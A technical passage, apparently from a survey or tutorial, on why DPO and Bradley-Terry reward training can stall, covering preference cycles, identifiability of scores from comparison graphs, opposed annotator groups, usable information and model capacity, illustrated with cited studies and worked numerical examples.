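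The decomposition works best when each comparison measures how strongly one item is preferred over the other. If each pair has only one label and every win is recorded as 1, the remainder can be above zero even without a cycle. For example, if A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, the ranking is consistent, but A's lead over C is recorded as 1 when it should be 2, the sum of the other two leads. Collecting several labels per pair, or ratings of preference strength, reduces this problem.

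Noise also leaves a remainder, so a developer needs to know how large a remainder noise alone would leave if the preferences were transitive. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, derive tests for whether the remainder is larger than that, mainly for comparisons that record the size of the difference between two items. In their simulations, these tests detected cycles much more often than a test based on Kendall and Babington Smith's count. They also found persistent cycles among American professional basketball teams.

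### When every response appears in one comparison

Neither method can detect intransitive preferences in the most common kind of DPO dataset, which has two responses per prompt and one comparison between them. There are no complete triads to count, and the decomposition fits each comparison perfectly by setting the score difference to match it. Singh and Davidov prove that the remainder is zero whenever the comparisons form a tree (a network without loops), whatever the true preferences are, so more labels on the same pairs would not help.

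The number of independent loops in a dataset's comparisons measures how much intransitivity we could detect. If c comparisons connect the k responses to one prompt, they form c − k + 1 independent loops. Two responses with one comparison have no loops, and neither do four responses that annotators compare in a chain. Four responses with all six comparisons have three independent loops.

Cycles can still stall a run on data like this. Suppose that annotators prefer short answers to detailed ones, detailed answers to friendly ones and friendly answers to short ones, and that each prompt has two answers of different types. Each comparison looks consistent by itself, but a reward model gives a short answer the same score whether the other answer is detailed or friendly. If the three combinations are equally common and the prompt doesn't indicate which types are being compared, the lowest loss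 the model can achieve on new pairs is ln 2.

A developer who suspects such a cycle can treat the types as the items. Three types give three pairs to compare, which form a single loop, and thousands of prompts then contribute data to each pair. This works only if the developer has guessed the right types.

### Cycles in a group's votes

A group can have cyclic preferences even if each member is consistent. If a third of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Researchers call this a Condorcet cycle, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described it in the eighteenth century.

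Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that, if there are no exact ties, a reward model can score the majority's choice higher in every pair only when there is no Condorcet cycle. This is a weak requirement, since only the order of the scores matters. They also show that any Condorcet cycle contains a cycle of three, so a developer with majority votes on every pair needs to check only groups of three.

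How often such cycles occur depends on how annotators' rankings vary. Three responses can be ranked in six ways. In a simulation, Liu and colleagues found that about 6 per cent of all ways of dividing a population among these six rankings produce a cycle. They also prove that if at least three annotators draw their rankings at random, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. This result holds when all rankings are equally likely, and under a model in which some responses tend to rank higher than others, within fixed limits.

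This is a theorem about random rankings, not a measurement of real annotators. Its conclusion holds if there is even one cycle among hundreds of responses, and that cycle may involve three responses that are almost tied. A reward model could get that cycle wrong and still predict nearly every label correctly.

There is also a limit on how strong a vote cycle can be. A consistent annotator agrees with at most two of the three links, since agreeing with all three would be a cycle. Across the whole group, the three majorities therefore can't average more than two thirds. Consistent annotators could never produce the 90 per cent cycle above, or even the version with one link at 60 per cent. The strongest balanced cycle they can produce is Condorcet's own example, in which a separate probability for each pair would give a loss of 0.637. A stall caused by votes on three responses thus hides a possible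 improvement of at most 0.057. (Annotators can also disagree without creating a cycle, which raises a different problem, that of whether the data identify a score at all.)

### Cycles in one judge

Stronger cycles require an inconsistent judge. This matters for DPO because in many datasets a single language model supplies all the labels. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested seven open-weight models on four tasks. The models chose which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two American cities was larger, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, and the models judged all 1,225 pairs repeatedly, with four prompt wordings and in both orders.

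For every triad, the researchers measured how far the preferences fell short of strong stochastic transitivity. They compared the average shortfall with what sampling noise would produce if each item had a single score. This test didn't assume a particular curve relating scores to probabilities. In nearly every case the shortfall was too large to be noise. It remained significant (p < 0.01) for every model and task within a single prompt wording and order, so position bias and wording can't fully explain it.

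In one example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. Violations also include cases without a cycle, such as A beating C only 70 per cent of the time when A beats B and B beats C 90 per cent of the time. That case matches the 30 per cent row of the earlier table, where a reward model would learn a good deal. The study shows that single scores fit these models' choices imperfectly, but a low p-value doesn't mean the misfit is large enough to keep a loss near ln 2.

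Chawla and colleagues suggest that each model follows one consistent ranking on some occasions and a different one on others. A mixture of rankings often predicted held-out choices better than a single ranking did. If this is the whole explanation, the limit of two thirds also applies to a single model, so its cycles can't be very strong. But in eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fitted mixture had only one component. A single Bradley-Terry ranking is always transitive, so something else must explain the violations in those cases.

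A judge may use different criteria for different pairs. It might choose by accuracy when one answer contains an obvious mistake, by length when both are correct, and by tone when the lengths are similar. Such a judge could produce a stable cycle at 90 per cent or more. Earlier studies reviewed by Pokharel and colleagues found that cycles in language models' judgments are more common when the items are close in quality and when the judge is a weaker model. Datasets with many near-ties are therefore likely to contain more cycles, which can make the two problems hard to separate.

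### Models that score pairs directly

A model that isn't limited to one score per response can represent a cycle. The simplest kind reads the prompt and both responses together and predicts which response wins. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out two drawbacks. Swapping the order of the responses can change the prediction, and ranking 100 responses takes 4,950 readings, one for each pair, while a reward model needs 100.

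Their alternative, the General Preference Model, reads each response separately but gives it a vector of several numbers. In the simplest version, the vector is a direction on a circle, and the log-odds that A beats B are

λ × sin(θ_B − θ_A),

where θ is each response's angle and λ sets the strength of the preferences. Swapping A and B reverses the sign, so the two probabilities always add up to one. Placing A, B and C at 0, 120 and 240 degrees gives a balanced cycle. With λ = 2.54, each response beats the next one 90 per cent of the time, and the loss is 0.325. If the vectors don't have to be the same length, the Bradley-Terry model is a special case in which one of the two numbers is the score and the other is a constant.

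Zhang and colleagues tested this on four datasets with artificial cycles, built from UltraFeedback's rating criteria. In one, honesty beat truthfulness, truthfulness beat helpfulness and helpfulness beat honesty. The new model predicted every test label correctly. Bradley-Terry reward models scored 62.4, 61.6, 50.0 and 62.9 per cent, which the paper describes as random guessing. Only the third score is at chance. A ranking can get at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle right, so if the test covered all three equally, the other scores were close to the maximum of 66.7 per cent.

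The General Preference Model also did better than Bradley-Terry on RewardBench, a general test of reward models. With a two-billion-parameter base model, it averaged 82.3 per cent, compared with 74.9 for Bradley-Terry, but with eight billion parameters the gap was only 1.3 points. These gains don't show that ordinary preferences are cyclic, since a model with more outputs may be easier to train.

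Representing cycles can make it harder to represent a clear winner. In an example from Liu and colleagues, three responses form a cycle, but a fourth beats each of them 51 to 53 per cent of the time. On the circle, a response beats only those within the next 180 degrees. If the three responses are 120 degrees apart, no position has all of them within that range. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that adding dimensions makes a winner possible for some cycles, but that for any fixed number of dimensions there are cycles for which no winner is possible. The paper's model adds an ordinary score difference to the cyclic term, much as the Hodge decomposition does, so a response with a high enough score can beat every response in a cycle. It beat both older models on RewardBench 2, with a gain of 1.23 per cent on the two-billion-parameter model.

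Lowering the preference model's loss doesn't necessarily improve the language model. In a balanced cycle, each of the responses A, B and C does equally well on average against the other two. Zhang and colleagues' training method raises the probability of responses that score well on average against the language model's own output. If the language model already produces all three equally often, even a perfect preference model provides no training signal to change their probabilities.

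Pair models have a weaker error guarantee when preferences are transitive. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) compares two ways of estimating preferences among K responses when a single score per response is enough to describe them. One estimates each pair's preference probability from that pair's labels alone. The other estimates each response's score from all of its comparisons, so labels on A against C and B against C also help predict A against B. For the same number of labels, the upper bound on the largest error is about √K times as large for the pair method.

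This argument is based on bounds in a simplified setting, not on trained models. When preferences are nearly even, the actual standard errors differ by a factor of √(K/2), so the pair method needs K/2 times as many labels. That is 50 times as many for 100 responses but only twice as many for four. A neural pair model would probably need fewer extra labels than this, because it also learns from similar responses to other prompts. With two responses per prompt, the factor is one because there are no other comparisons for that prompt to learn from.

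## Comparisons that do not identify a score

Comparisons do not identify the scores when many different sets of scores fit them equally well. This is the opposite of a preference cycle, which no set of scores fits. More data of the same kind would not settle which set is right. This rarely stops the loss from falling, since the model can use any set that fits, but its predictions for new pairs may be no better than guesses.

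### Constants that cancel

The mildest case affects every dataset of comparisons. Comparisons depend only on score differences, so they can't determine the scores' overall level. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) sets the level by requiring the scores to sum to zero, which leaves the differences unchanged.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows that when both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, you can add a constant to every score for that prompt without changing the comparisons, and the constant can differ between prompts. DPO relies on this to cancel log Z, but it also means that the comparisons don't determine how scores on different prompts relate. If a reward model gives 3 to an answer about tax and 1 to a poem, the gap could come from the prompts rather than the quality of the answers. This matters to a developer who filters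 a mixed dataset with one score threshold, but it can't cause a stall.

### Items that never meet

Suppose annotators compare A with B and C with D, but never compare an item from one pair with an item from the other. A beats B 75 per cent of the time, and C beats D 75 per cent of the time. The best-fitting scores put A above B by log 3 = 1.10, and C above D by the same amount. Nothing fixes the distance between the two groups:

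| Score of A | B | C | D | Predicted chance that A beats C | Loss on the compared pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 0 | −1.90 | −3 | 95% | 0.562 |
| 1.10 | 0 | 1.10 | 0 | 50% | 0.562 |
| 1.10 | 0 | 4.10 | 3 | 5% | 0.562 |

More labels on the same two pairs, however many, would not favour any row over the others, but comparing B with C would. It would also let us predict how A compares with D, a pair nobody has labelled. Scores are comparable across the whole set only if the comparison graph is connected, meaning that a chain of comparisons links every item to every other.

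### Items that never lose

A connected graph still does not guarantee finite scores. Lester Ford gave the exact condition for the Bradley-Terry model in 1957, and *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) restates it. If we draw an arrow from the winner to the loser of each comparison, finite maximum-likelihood scores exist, and are unique up to a constant, exactly when we can follow arrows from every item to every other. Equivalently, however we divide the items into two groups, each group must have at least one win against the other.

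Take the same four items, with four comparisons of A with B and four of C with D, each split three to one. Now add four comparisons of B with C, and let B win them all. The graph is connected, but A and B together have never lost to C or D. The gaps within each group are still 1.10, while the gap between B and C has no best value:

| B's score minus C's | Average loss over the 12 comparisons |
|---|---|
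| 0 | 0.606 |
| 2 | 0.417 |
| 5 | 0.377 |
| No limit | Approaches 0.375 |

If C had won just one of the four, the best gap would have been 1.10.

This problem, unlike a disconnected graph, usually goes away with more data. If B's true chance of beating C is 90 per cent, C will win none of four comparisons 66 per cent of the time, but none of 44 comparisons only 1 per cent of the time. The scores are identifiable, but the sample is too small to give a finite estimate. The estimated gap stays infinite as data is added only if B is certain to beat C.

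Most DPO datasets violate Ford's condition on every pair, because the chosen response has won its only comparison. If each response had its own score, this would cause overconfidence, not a stall.

### How the comparison graph sets the error

Between a disconnected graph and a well-connected one there are many graphs that identify the scores but estimate them badly. Shah and colleagues measure this with the graph's Laplacian. For each comparison, write a vector x with +1 for one item, −1 for the other and 0 elsewhere. The Laplacian L is the average of xxᵀ over all n comparisons, so for any list of scores v,

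vᵀLv = the average squared score difference between compared items.

The second-smallest eigenvalue of L, λ₂, is the lowest value that vᵀLv can take when the scores v sum to zero and their squares sum to one. If the graph splits into two disconnected pieces, we can add the same constant to every score in one piece without changing any compared difference, so λ₂ = 0. When λ₂ is small but not zero, some large change in the scores would barely affect the compared differences.

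For d items, Shah and colleagues prove that the expected total squared error of the maximum-likelihood scores is at most a constant times d/(λ₂n) if the true scores stay within fixed bounds. No method can do better than order d²/n in the worst case. Comparing every pair equally often achieves that rate, and so does a star, in which one item is compared with each of the others.

Han and colleagues refine this by giving a bound for each pair of items. They treat the graph as an electrical network in which every comparison is a resistor. Resistances add along a chain, and parallel routes lower them. When preferences are nearly even and data plentiful, the standard error of a score difference is about 2√R, where R is the resistance between the two items and each comparison counts as one unit. For four items and 300 comparisons, this gives:

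| Comparison graph | λ₂ | Standard error for the worst pair | Total squared error as d grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six pairs, 50 times each | 0.667 | 0.20 | Order d²/n |
| Star, 100 per link | 0.333 | 0.28 | Order d²/n |
| Chain, 100 per link | 0.195 | 0.35 | Between d³/n and d⁴/n |
| Two separate links, 150 each | 0 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

The differences are small for four items but become very large for many. With 100 items, λ₂ is about 2,000 times smaller for a chain than for the complete graph. It is about 1,300 times smaller than for the complete graph when annotators compare items thoroughly within two groups of 50 but compare only one pair across the groups.

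However, a poorly connected graph does not raise the loss on the pairs it contains. Shah and colleagues also bound the error on compared pairs only, weighting each pair by how often it occurs, and that error has rate d/n for every connected graph. Poor connectivity harms predictions about items far apart in the graph, so it can't by itself keep the training loss at ln 2.

### Two fresh responses per prompt

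These results suit leaderboards better than preference training. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives the example of a chatbot leaderboard with 130 models and 1.7 million comparisons, or more than 26,000 per model. In reward modelling, N responses typically get only N/2 comparisons, so the graph consists of isolated links, and doubling the dataset just adds more of them.

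If a model stored a separate score for each response, starting at zero, its loss would be exactly ln 2 throughout the first epoch, because every response would be new. From the second epoch on, it would fit the training pairs better and better but never rise above chance on new ones. Real models can beat chance on new pairs only because their scores depend on features that many responses share.

For a score that is a weighted sum of features, w·φ, the margin is w·δ, where δ is the chosen response's features minus the rejected one's. Stack these differences as the rows of a matrix D, with one column per feature. Changing the weights from w to w + v leaves every training margin the same exactly when Dv = 0. The data therefore determine all the weights only if D has full column rank, which means that no column is zero and none is a weighted sum of the others. (Connectivity is a special case.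 If each item has its own feature, the changes with Dv = 0 are those that add a constant to every score in a connected group.)

A small example shows both ways to fail. Suppose that the features are accuracy, length and politeness. In every training pair one response is more accurate by one unit and also longer by one unit, and the two are equally polite. Accuracy and length always differ together, so only the sum of their weights matters, and politeness never differs at all:

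| Weights on accuracy, length, politeness | Margin on training pairs | Margin for an accurate answer over a longer, inaccurate one | Margin for a polite answer over a rude one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 2, 5 | 2 | −2 | 5 |

All three rows give the same training loss. Gradient descent starting from zero leads to the middle row, because every update is a multiple of (1, 1, 0). That model's training log would look normal, but its accuracy would be exactly at chance on both kinds of new pair. If politeness were also the only thing annotators cared about, the training pairs would all be near-ties, and the run would also stall.

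D can't have full rank for a large network, because 60,000 pairs give it at most 60,000 independent rows, while a DPO run may tune billions of parameters. But a new pair can be predicted without identifying the weights, as long as its δ is a weighted sum of the training δ's. In DPO, the difference between the two log-probability gradients takes the place of δ for small changes to the model. Larger changes also alter the features, so a network's behaviour on politeness could shift in ways this argument doesn't cover.

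*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) extends the idea to any class of models. For any two candidate scoring functions, it considers the ratio of how much their margins differ on the training pairs to how much the functions differ on the test responses. The connectivity degree is the lowest such ratio over all candidates. If it is zero, two functions can agree on all the training pairs and disagree on the test responses. For separate item scores, the connectivity degree is equivalent to λ₂, and for weighted features it is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix.

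They measured it by training linear scoring heads on frozen Llama 3.1 8B features, with 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets. The test used UltraFeedback responses relabelled by a strong reward model:

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

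Pukdee and colleagues conclude that connectivity explains differences that margins do not, such as SHP's lead over the two safety-related datasets. Four datasets are too few to establish this, and PKU-SafeRLHF did slightly better than HH-RLHF with about a quarter of the connectivity. None of the four came near chance, which is more useful for understanding a stalled run. Ordinary datasets seem to vary enough features that a mismatch with the test lowers accuracy somewhat but leaves most of the signal.

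Developers can add variation by choosing different pairs. Sun and colleagues argue that reward models gain from comparisons between responses to different prompts, which also fix the constant offsets between the prompts' rewards. Standard DPO can't use such pairs, because log Z depends on the prompt and no longer cancels.

### Annotators with opposite tastes

Missing information about the annotators can hold the training loss itself at ln 2, which missing links and features can't do. Suppose half the annotators have weights w and the other half have −w. One group prefers A with probability σ(w·δ) and the other with probability σ(−w·δ). These probabilities add up to one, so the pooled labels split 50–50 on every pair. If each group picks its preferred response 90 per cent of the time, a separate model for each group would reach a loss of 0.325, but a shared model without annotator information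 can't get below ln 2.

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024) use this example in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* to prove that binary comparisons can't identify the mix of tastes in a population when each annotator labels one pair. Two opposed groups give the same data as a population with no preferences at all, however many people take part. (A survey, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), credits the result to "Qin et al.", but the title it cites is that of Chidambaram and colleagues' paper.)

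Training stalls exactly at chance only if two groups of equal size hold opposite views on everything. If the split is 60–40, the smaller group has the same effect as flipping 40 per cent of the labels. If members of each group choose consistently with their group's view 90 per cent of the time, the majority's choice wins 58 per cent of the time, and the lowest achievable loss is 0.680.

Chidambaram and colleagues simulated a partial version with phrases that describe personality traits. Two opposite personalities each made up 30 per cent of the annotators, and a third made up the remaining 40 per cent. Ordinary DPO scored 53 and 51 per cent on the opposed groups and 67 per cent on the third. Models trained separately on each group, with the true group labels and plenty of data, scored 76, 77 and 71 per cent. Ordinary DPO's average accuracy, weighted by group size, is about 58 per cent, so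 a developer watching only the average would see a weak signal and miss that two groups were near chance.

Such complete opposition is probably rare. In a second simulation, based on opinion polls from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, ordinary DPO scored 68 to 75 per cent for every country. However, the rejected answers were random alternatives, so the countries disagreed less than they would have on divisive questions alone.

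Even when pooled labels favour one response, they may not identify the score a developer wants. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives an example in which 90 per cent of users slightly prefer one response (a reward of 1 against 0.5), while the rest find it offensive (−10 against 0.5). That response has a lower average reward than the other (−0.1 against 0.5), but it wins 56 per cent of comparisons, so DPO favours it.

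### What more informative labels add

A 50–50 split has at least three possible explanations, which call for different remedies. Annotators may answer at random, they may belong to opposed groups, or they may see no difference and choose only because the form requires it. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous binary labels can't separate these, and show which extra labels can:

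| Cause of the 50–50 split | Two annotators disagree | One annotator disagrees with their own earlier label | "No preference" answers, when allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Opposed groups, each 90% consistent | 50% | 18% | 0% |
| Forced choices between ties | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The gap between the two disagreement rates measures how much annotators persistently differ from one another. An annotator's lean is the probability of choosing A minus the probability of choosing B, and the gap is half the variance of the lean across annotators. In the middle row, the leans are +0.8 and −0.8, so the variance is 0.64 and the gap is 32 percentage points.

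Saravanan and colleagues tested this only on synthetic data, and it assumes that repeated labels are independent. An annotator who remembers their first answer will look more consistent than they are. One who breaks every tie by picking the longer response will also look consistent, despite having no real preference.

Finding a lasting split does not identify who belongs to which group. If the developer knows the groups, they can solve this by adding each annotator's group to the prompt or training a separate model for each group. If they know only the annotators' identities, each person's labels must cover enough different features to identify that person's weights. This is the rank condition applied to each annotator separately, and meeting it for a realistic reward model would take an impractical number of labels per person. Pooling information across similar annotators reduces that number.

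Chidambaram and colleagues' other remedy is to ask each annotator to pick a favourite from three responses. Suppose the responses have values of −1, 0 and +1 on one feature, and two equal groups of annotators weight that feature by +2 and −2. Every pair still splits 50–50. But in a three-way choice each group mostly picks the response it values most, so the two outer responses each get 44 per cent of the choices and the middle one gets 12 per cent. Annotators with no preferences would choose each response a third of the time.

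An econometrics theorem published by Fox and colleagues in 2012 generalizes this result. If rewards are weighted sums of known features, then one three-way choice from each of an unlimited number of people identifies the whole distribution of tastes. The theorem also requires that the features vary freely around zero, that tastes be unrelated to which prompts and responses people see, and that extreme tastes be rare enough.

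Learning the groups from a real sample is much harder than identifying them in principle. In the personality simulation, Chidambaram and colleagues used a method that alternates between guessing each annotator's group and training a model for each group. With binary labels, it scored 52 and 55 per cent on the opposed groups. Three-way choices raised both figures to 58 per cent, still far below the 76 and 77 per cent reached with the true group labels.

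### Where each failure shows up

| Situation | Loss on training pairs | Predictions for new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Free constant, overall or for each prompt | Unaffected | Unaffected within a prompt |
| Groups of items that never meet | Can fall below ln 2 | Arbitrary between groups |
| A group that never loses | Can fall below ln 2 | Often overconfident |
| Separate score for every response, one comparison each | ln 2 in the first epoch, then falls | At chance |
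| Feature that never differs within a pair | Can fall through other features | At chance if only that feature differs |
| Equal, opposed groups with no group information | ln 2, unless the model memorises labels | At chance on pooled labels |

Only the problem in the last row keeps the training loss at ln 2 without any fault in the model. The missing feature is the hardest of these problems to notice, because held-out pairs from the same dataset don't differ in that feature either. Accuracy on those pairs can be high while accuracy on the comparisons users care about is at chance, so a developer has to test the model on pairs built to differ in the missing feature.

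## Model capacity

A model can fail to learn a preference even when the pairs identify it. People often say that such a model is too small, which could mean any of three things:

- No setting of the model's weights ranks the pairs correctly.
- A suitable setting exists, but pretraining hasn't given the model features that carry over from the training pairs to new ones.
- The model has the features, but the trainable part can't use them. That part may be a scoring head, a small adapter or all of the weights.

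Preference optimization runs almost never stall because the model is too small to store the labels. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from Thinking Machines, cites research showing that a network can store about 2 bits per parameter. A preference label carries at most one bit, so 60,000 labels would fill about 30,000 parameters. Even GPT-2, an early and very small language model, has 124 million parameters.

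### Why memorised pairs may not help with new ones

Suppose again that the margin is w·δ, a weighted sum of the differences between the two responses' features. If there are more features than pairs, and no pair's δ is a weighted sum of the others, then for any set of labels, even random ones, there is a w that fits them. The margin on a new pair depends on how its δ overlaps with those in the training data.

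Suppose there are 1,000 training pairs and 100,000 features, each δ is a random direction of length 1, and w is five times the sum of the training δ's. Each training pair then has a margin of about 5, and the training loss is below 0.01. A new δ is almost at right angles to all the training δ's. Its small overlaps with them add up to a margin of about 0.5 in either direction, unrelated to the label, so held-out accuracy is 50 per cent and held-out loss is about 0.72.

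If every δ has a small component in one shared direction, making up a ten-thousandth of its squared length, the model memorises the training pairs just as well as before, with margins rising only to about 5.5. But the shared components add up over the 1,000 pairs while the rest mostly cancel, which gives the model a feature that carries over to new pairs. Those pairs get an average margin of 0.5, and the model ranks about 84 per cent of them correctly.

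Real models often do some of both. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) trained GPT-2 to tell whether two questions mean the same thing. After 40 epochs on 2,830 examples, the training loss was 0.033. The held-out loss was 0.770, which is worse than assigning each answer a probability of 50 per cent every time, but held-out accuracy was still 78.7 per cent. After eight epochs on 283,000 examples, the training loss was 0.200, the held-out loss was 0.280, and held-out accuracy was 88.7 per cent.

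### Usable information

Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, measure how much a dataset offers to a particular kind of model. They build on a definition by Xu and colleagues. For a family of models V, let H(Y) be the lowest expected loss that any member can reach when predicting the label without seeing the input, and H(Y|X) the lowest when it does see the input. The usable information is the difference:

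I(X→Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

If the two responses in each pair appear in random order, a model without the input can do no better than a 50 per cent guess, so H(Y) is ln 2. The usable information is ln 2 minus the lowest expected loss with the input. For example, a lowest loss of 0.611 gives 0.082 nats of usable information, or 0.12 bits out of a possible 1.

Shannon's mutual information, the standard measure of how much information one variable carries about another, assumes unlimited computation. Encrypting every response would leave the mutual information unchanged, but hardly any model could still learn from the preference pairs.

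A simpler example needs no encryption. Suppose half the prompts ask for a detailed answer and half for a brief one. Every pair has a long response and a short one, and annotators choose the kind that the prompt asked for 90 per cent of the time. Code length as +1 for long and −1 for short, and the request as +1 for detailed and −1 for brief:

| Prompt asks for | Usual winner | Winner's length minus loser's | Same difference for request × length |
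|---|---|---|---|
| Detail | Long | +2 | +2 |
| Brevity | Short | −2 | +2 |

A model that adds separate terms for length and request can't learn this preference. The request is the same for both responses, so its term cancels. Any weight on length favors the usual winner on half the prompts and the usual loser equally on the other half, so the best weight is zero and the loss stays at 0.693. A model that also includes the product of length and request can give it a weight of 1.10, which puts the usual winner ahead by 2.20 and lowers the loss to 0.325. The pairs therefore contain 0.368 nats of usable information for this model family and none for the additive one.

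If a pretrained network already represents whether an answer suits the request, training a scoring head is enough. If it represents only the answer's length and the request separately, training the head alone will stall, and the earlier layers have to learn to combine the two.

Usable information is limited as a measure of capacity because it is defined by the best member of a model family, whether or not training on a limited dataset would find that member. For example, the earlier model that stores a separate score for every response never beats chance on new responses. Its usable information is still the full 0.368 nats, because some setting of its scores reproduces the annotators' preferences.

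For the same reason, a larger model family never has less usable information than a smaller one it contains, as long as both can model the labels without the input. In practice, a larger model can still do worse. Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate usable information from the loss on held-out data. On a sentence-comparison task, their estimates for four models had fallen to their lowest by the tenth epoch, although accuracy had barely declined. A low estimate may therefore come from overfitting rather than a lack of capacity.

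They also warn that models with frozen parameters may not meet the technical definition, which requires that a family of models be able to ignore its input. This matters little for preference pairs in random order, because a scoring head with zero weights or, in DPO, an adapter that leaves the model unchanged gives every pair a probability of one half.

### WorldPM: 15 million pairs and three model sizes

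In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran one of the largest experiments on model size in preference training. They collected about 15 million pairs of answers from the StackExchange question-and-answer forums and treated the answer with more net votes as the chosen one. They then trained reward models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters for one epoch, starting from Qwen2.5 language models.

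They measured the loss on 12 test sets from other sources:

| Type of test | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial: spotting planted errors and off-topic or incomplete answers | Loss falls with more data | Falls | Falls |
| Objective: code, mathematics, factual knowledge and following instructions | No generalisation on any test | Falls slightly on two tests, rises on some harder ones | Falls on all tests |
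| Subjective: judgments by the public, trained annotators and GPT-4 | No downward trend | No downward trend | No downward trend |

The smallest model probably lacked the knowledge needed to recognise a correct answer to a hard question, which training on votes would not easily supply. It had spare capacity, since at 2 bits per parameter it could store about 3 billion bits, 200 times the number of labels. Its loss fell on the adversarial tests, so it hadn't stalled.

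However, the experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of model size. All three models used the same learning rate, which Wang and colleagues had tuned only on the 7-billion-parameter model, so a poor learning rate could explain some of the smallest model's failure. The larger models also started with better pretrained features, so the comparison can't separate the effect of those features from the effect of having more parameters.

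The training loss of the 72-billion-parameter model fell steadily with the logarithm of the data until about 12.6 million pairs, then dropped suddenly, just as the gradient spiked. Wang and colleagues call this a "moment of epiphany" and suggest that the model had found a more general representation of preferences. A change in the mix of data or a brief instability in the optimiser could produce a similar pattern, and repeating the run with the data in a different order would help to distinguish these explanations. The loss had already been falling for more than 1,200 steps before the sudden drop, so the run had not been stalled.

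### Why the subjective tests did not improve

Wang and colleagues attribute the flat subjective results mainly to style. Early in training, the reward models relied heavily on length. They quickly reached 82 per cent accuracy on validation pairs whose chosen answer was longer, compared with 57 per cent on pairs whose chosen answer was shorter. Accuracy then rose slowly on the pairs with shorter chosen answers and stayed about the same on the others. Larger models and more data weakened the link between style and score, but some of the people and models that labelled the subjective tests still favoured long, heavily formatted answers.

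To check this, the researchers fitted each test's labels with a weighted sum of the reward model's score difference and the differences in length and formatting. After this adjustment for style, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion one on the public's judgments, though still slightly worse on GPT-4's. More training data still brought no improvement, which they call an open question. The adjustment also changed little on the test labelled by trained annotators.

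There are several other possible explanations:

- **Other conflicts of taste.** Forum voters and the test annotators may disagree about tone or level of detail, which the adjustment didn't cover. Wang and colleagues suspect this themselves.
- **Noisy test labels.** In one of their examples, the annotator preferred a false mathematical proof to a correct refutation. Random errors would make any improvement look smaller, but they wouldn't remove it unless the models had already reached the agreement ceiling.
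- **Overconfidence.** Margins that grow too large can raise the loss without changing accuracy. This can't be the whole explanation, because the style analysis also rescaled the scores to fit the labels, and more data still didn't help.
- **The forums' subject matter.** This looks unlikely. In a smaller experiment, a model trained only on the mathematics forum matched the public's judgments 62.9 per cent of the time, compared with 62.8 per cent for one trained on all the forums.

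The forum training gave the models features that were useful for subjective judgments, even though the loss on that test stayed flat during the training. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the 72-billion-parameter model on about 7,000 pairs from HelpSteer2. Its style-adjusted accuracy on the public's judgments was 66.7 per cent when they started from WorldPM, compared with 64.8 per cent when they started from the ordinary language model.

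### Size and difficult pairs in DPO

WorldPM used reward models, but Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) studied DPO. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, they argue that some pairs are too difficult for smaller models. To measure difficulty, they trained on a random half of the data and measured the loss on each pair in the other half, using three random splits. They then trained Qwen2.5 models on growing shares of a 7,000-pair dataset, starting with the easiest pairs. They fitted a curve to the win rates and estimated that the best share was 64 per cent for the 3-billion-parameter model and 81 per cent for the 14-billion-parameter model.

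To test whether the difficult pairs were mislabelled, the researchers reversed the labels of the hardest 40 per cent. This didn't prevent the drop in performance, and neither did changing the learning rate. But reversing the labels would help only if most of them were wrong. If many pairs were near-ties with arbitrary labels, the reversed labels would be just as bad.

The link with model size is better evidence for a limit on capacity, although larger models might just be less affected by noise. The link is consistent with Shen and colleagues' finding that dissimilar pairs mainly helped their 350-million-parameter reward model. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* recommends removing the hardest pairs, but *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) warns that removing them can hurt DPO, even though pairs with small score gaps slow DPO training.

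A larger judge doesn't always produce a better model either. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) used judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to train a 4-billion-parameter language model. Larger judges generally produced better models, but among judges that reasoned before answering, the 8-billion-parameter one did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one.

### How much an adapter can learn

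Many preference runs train only an adapter. The most common type, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes each weight matrix W and adds a trainable change:

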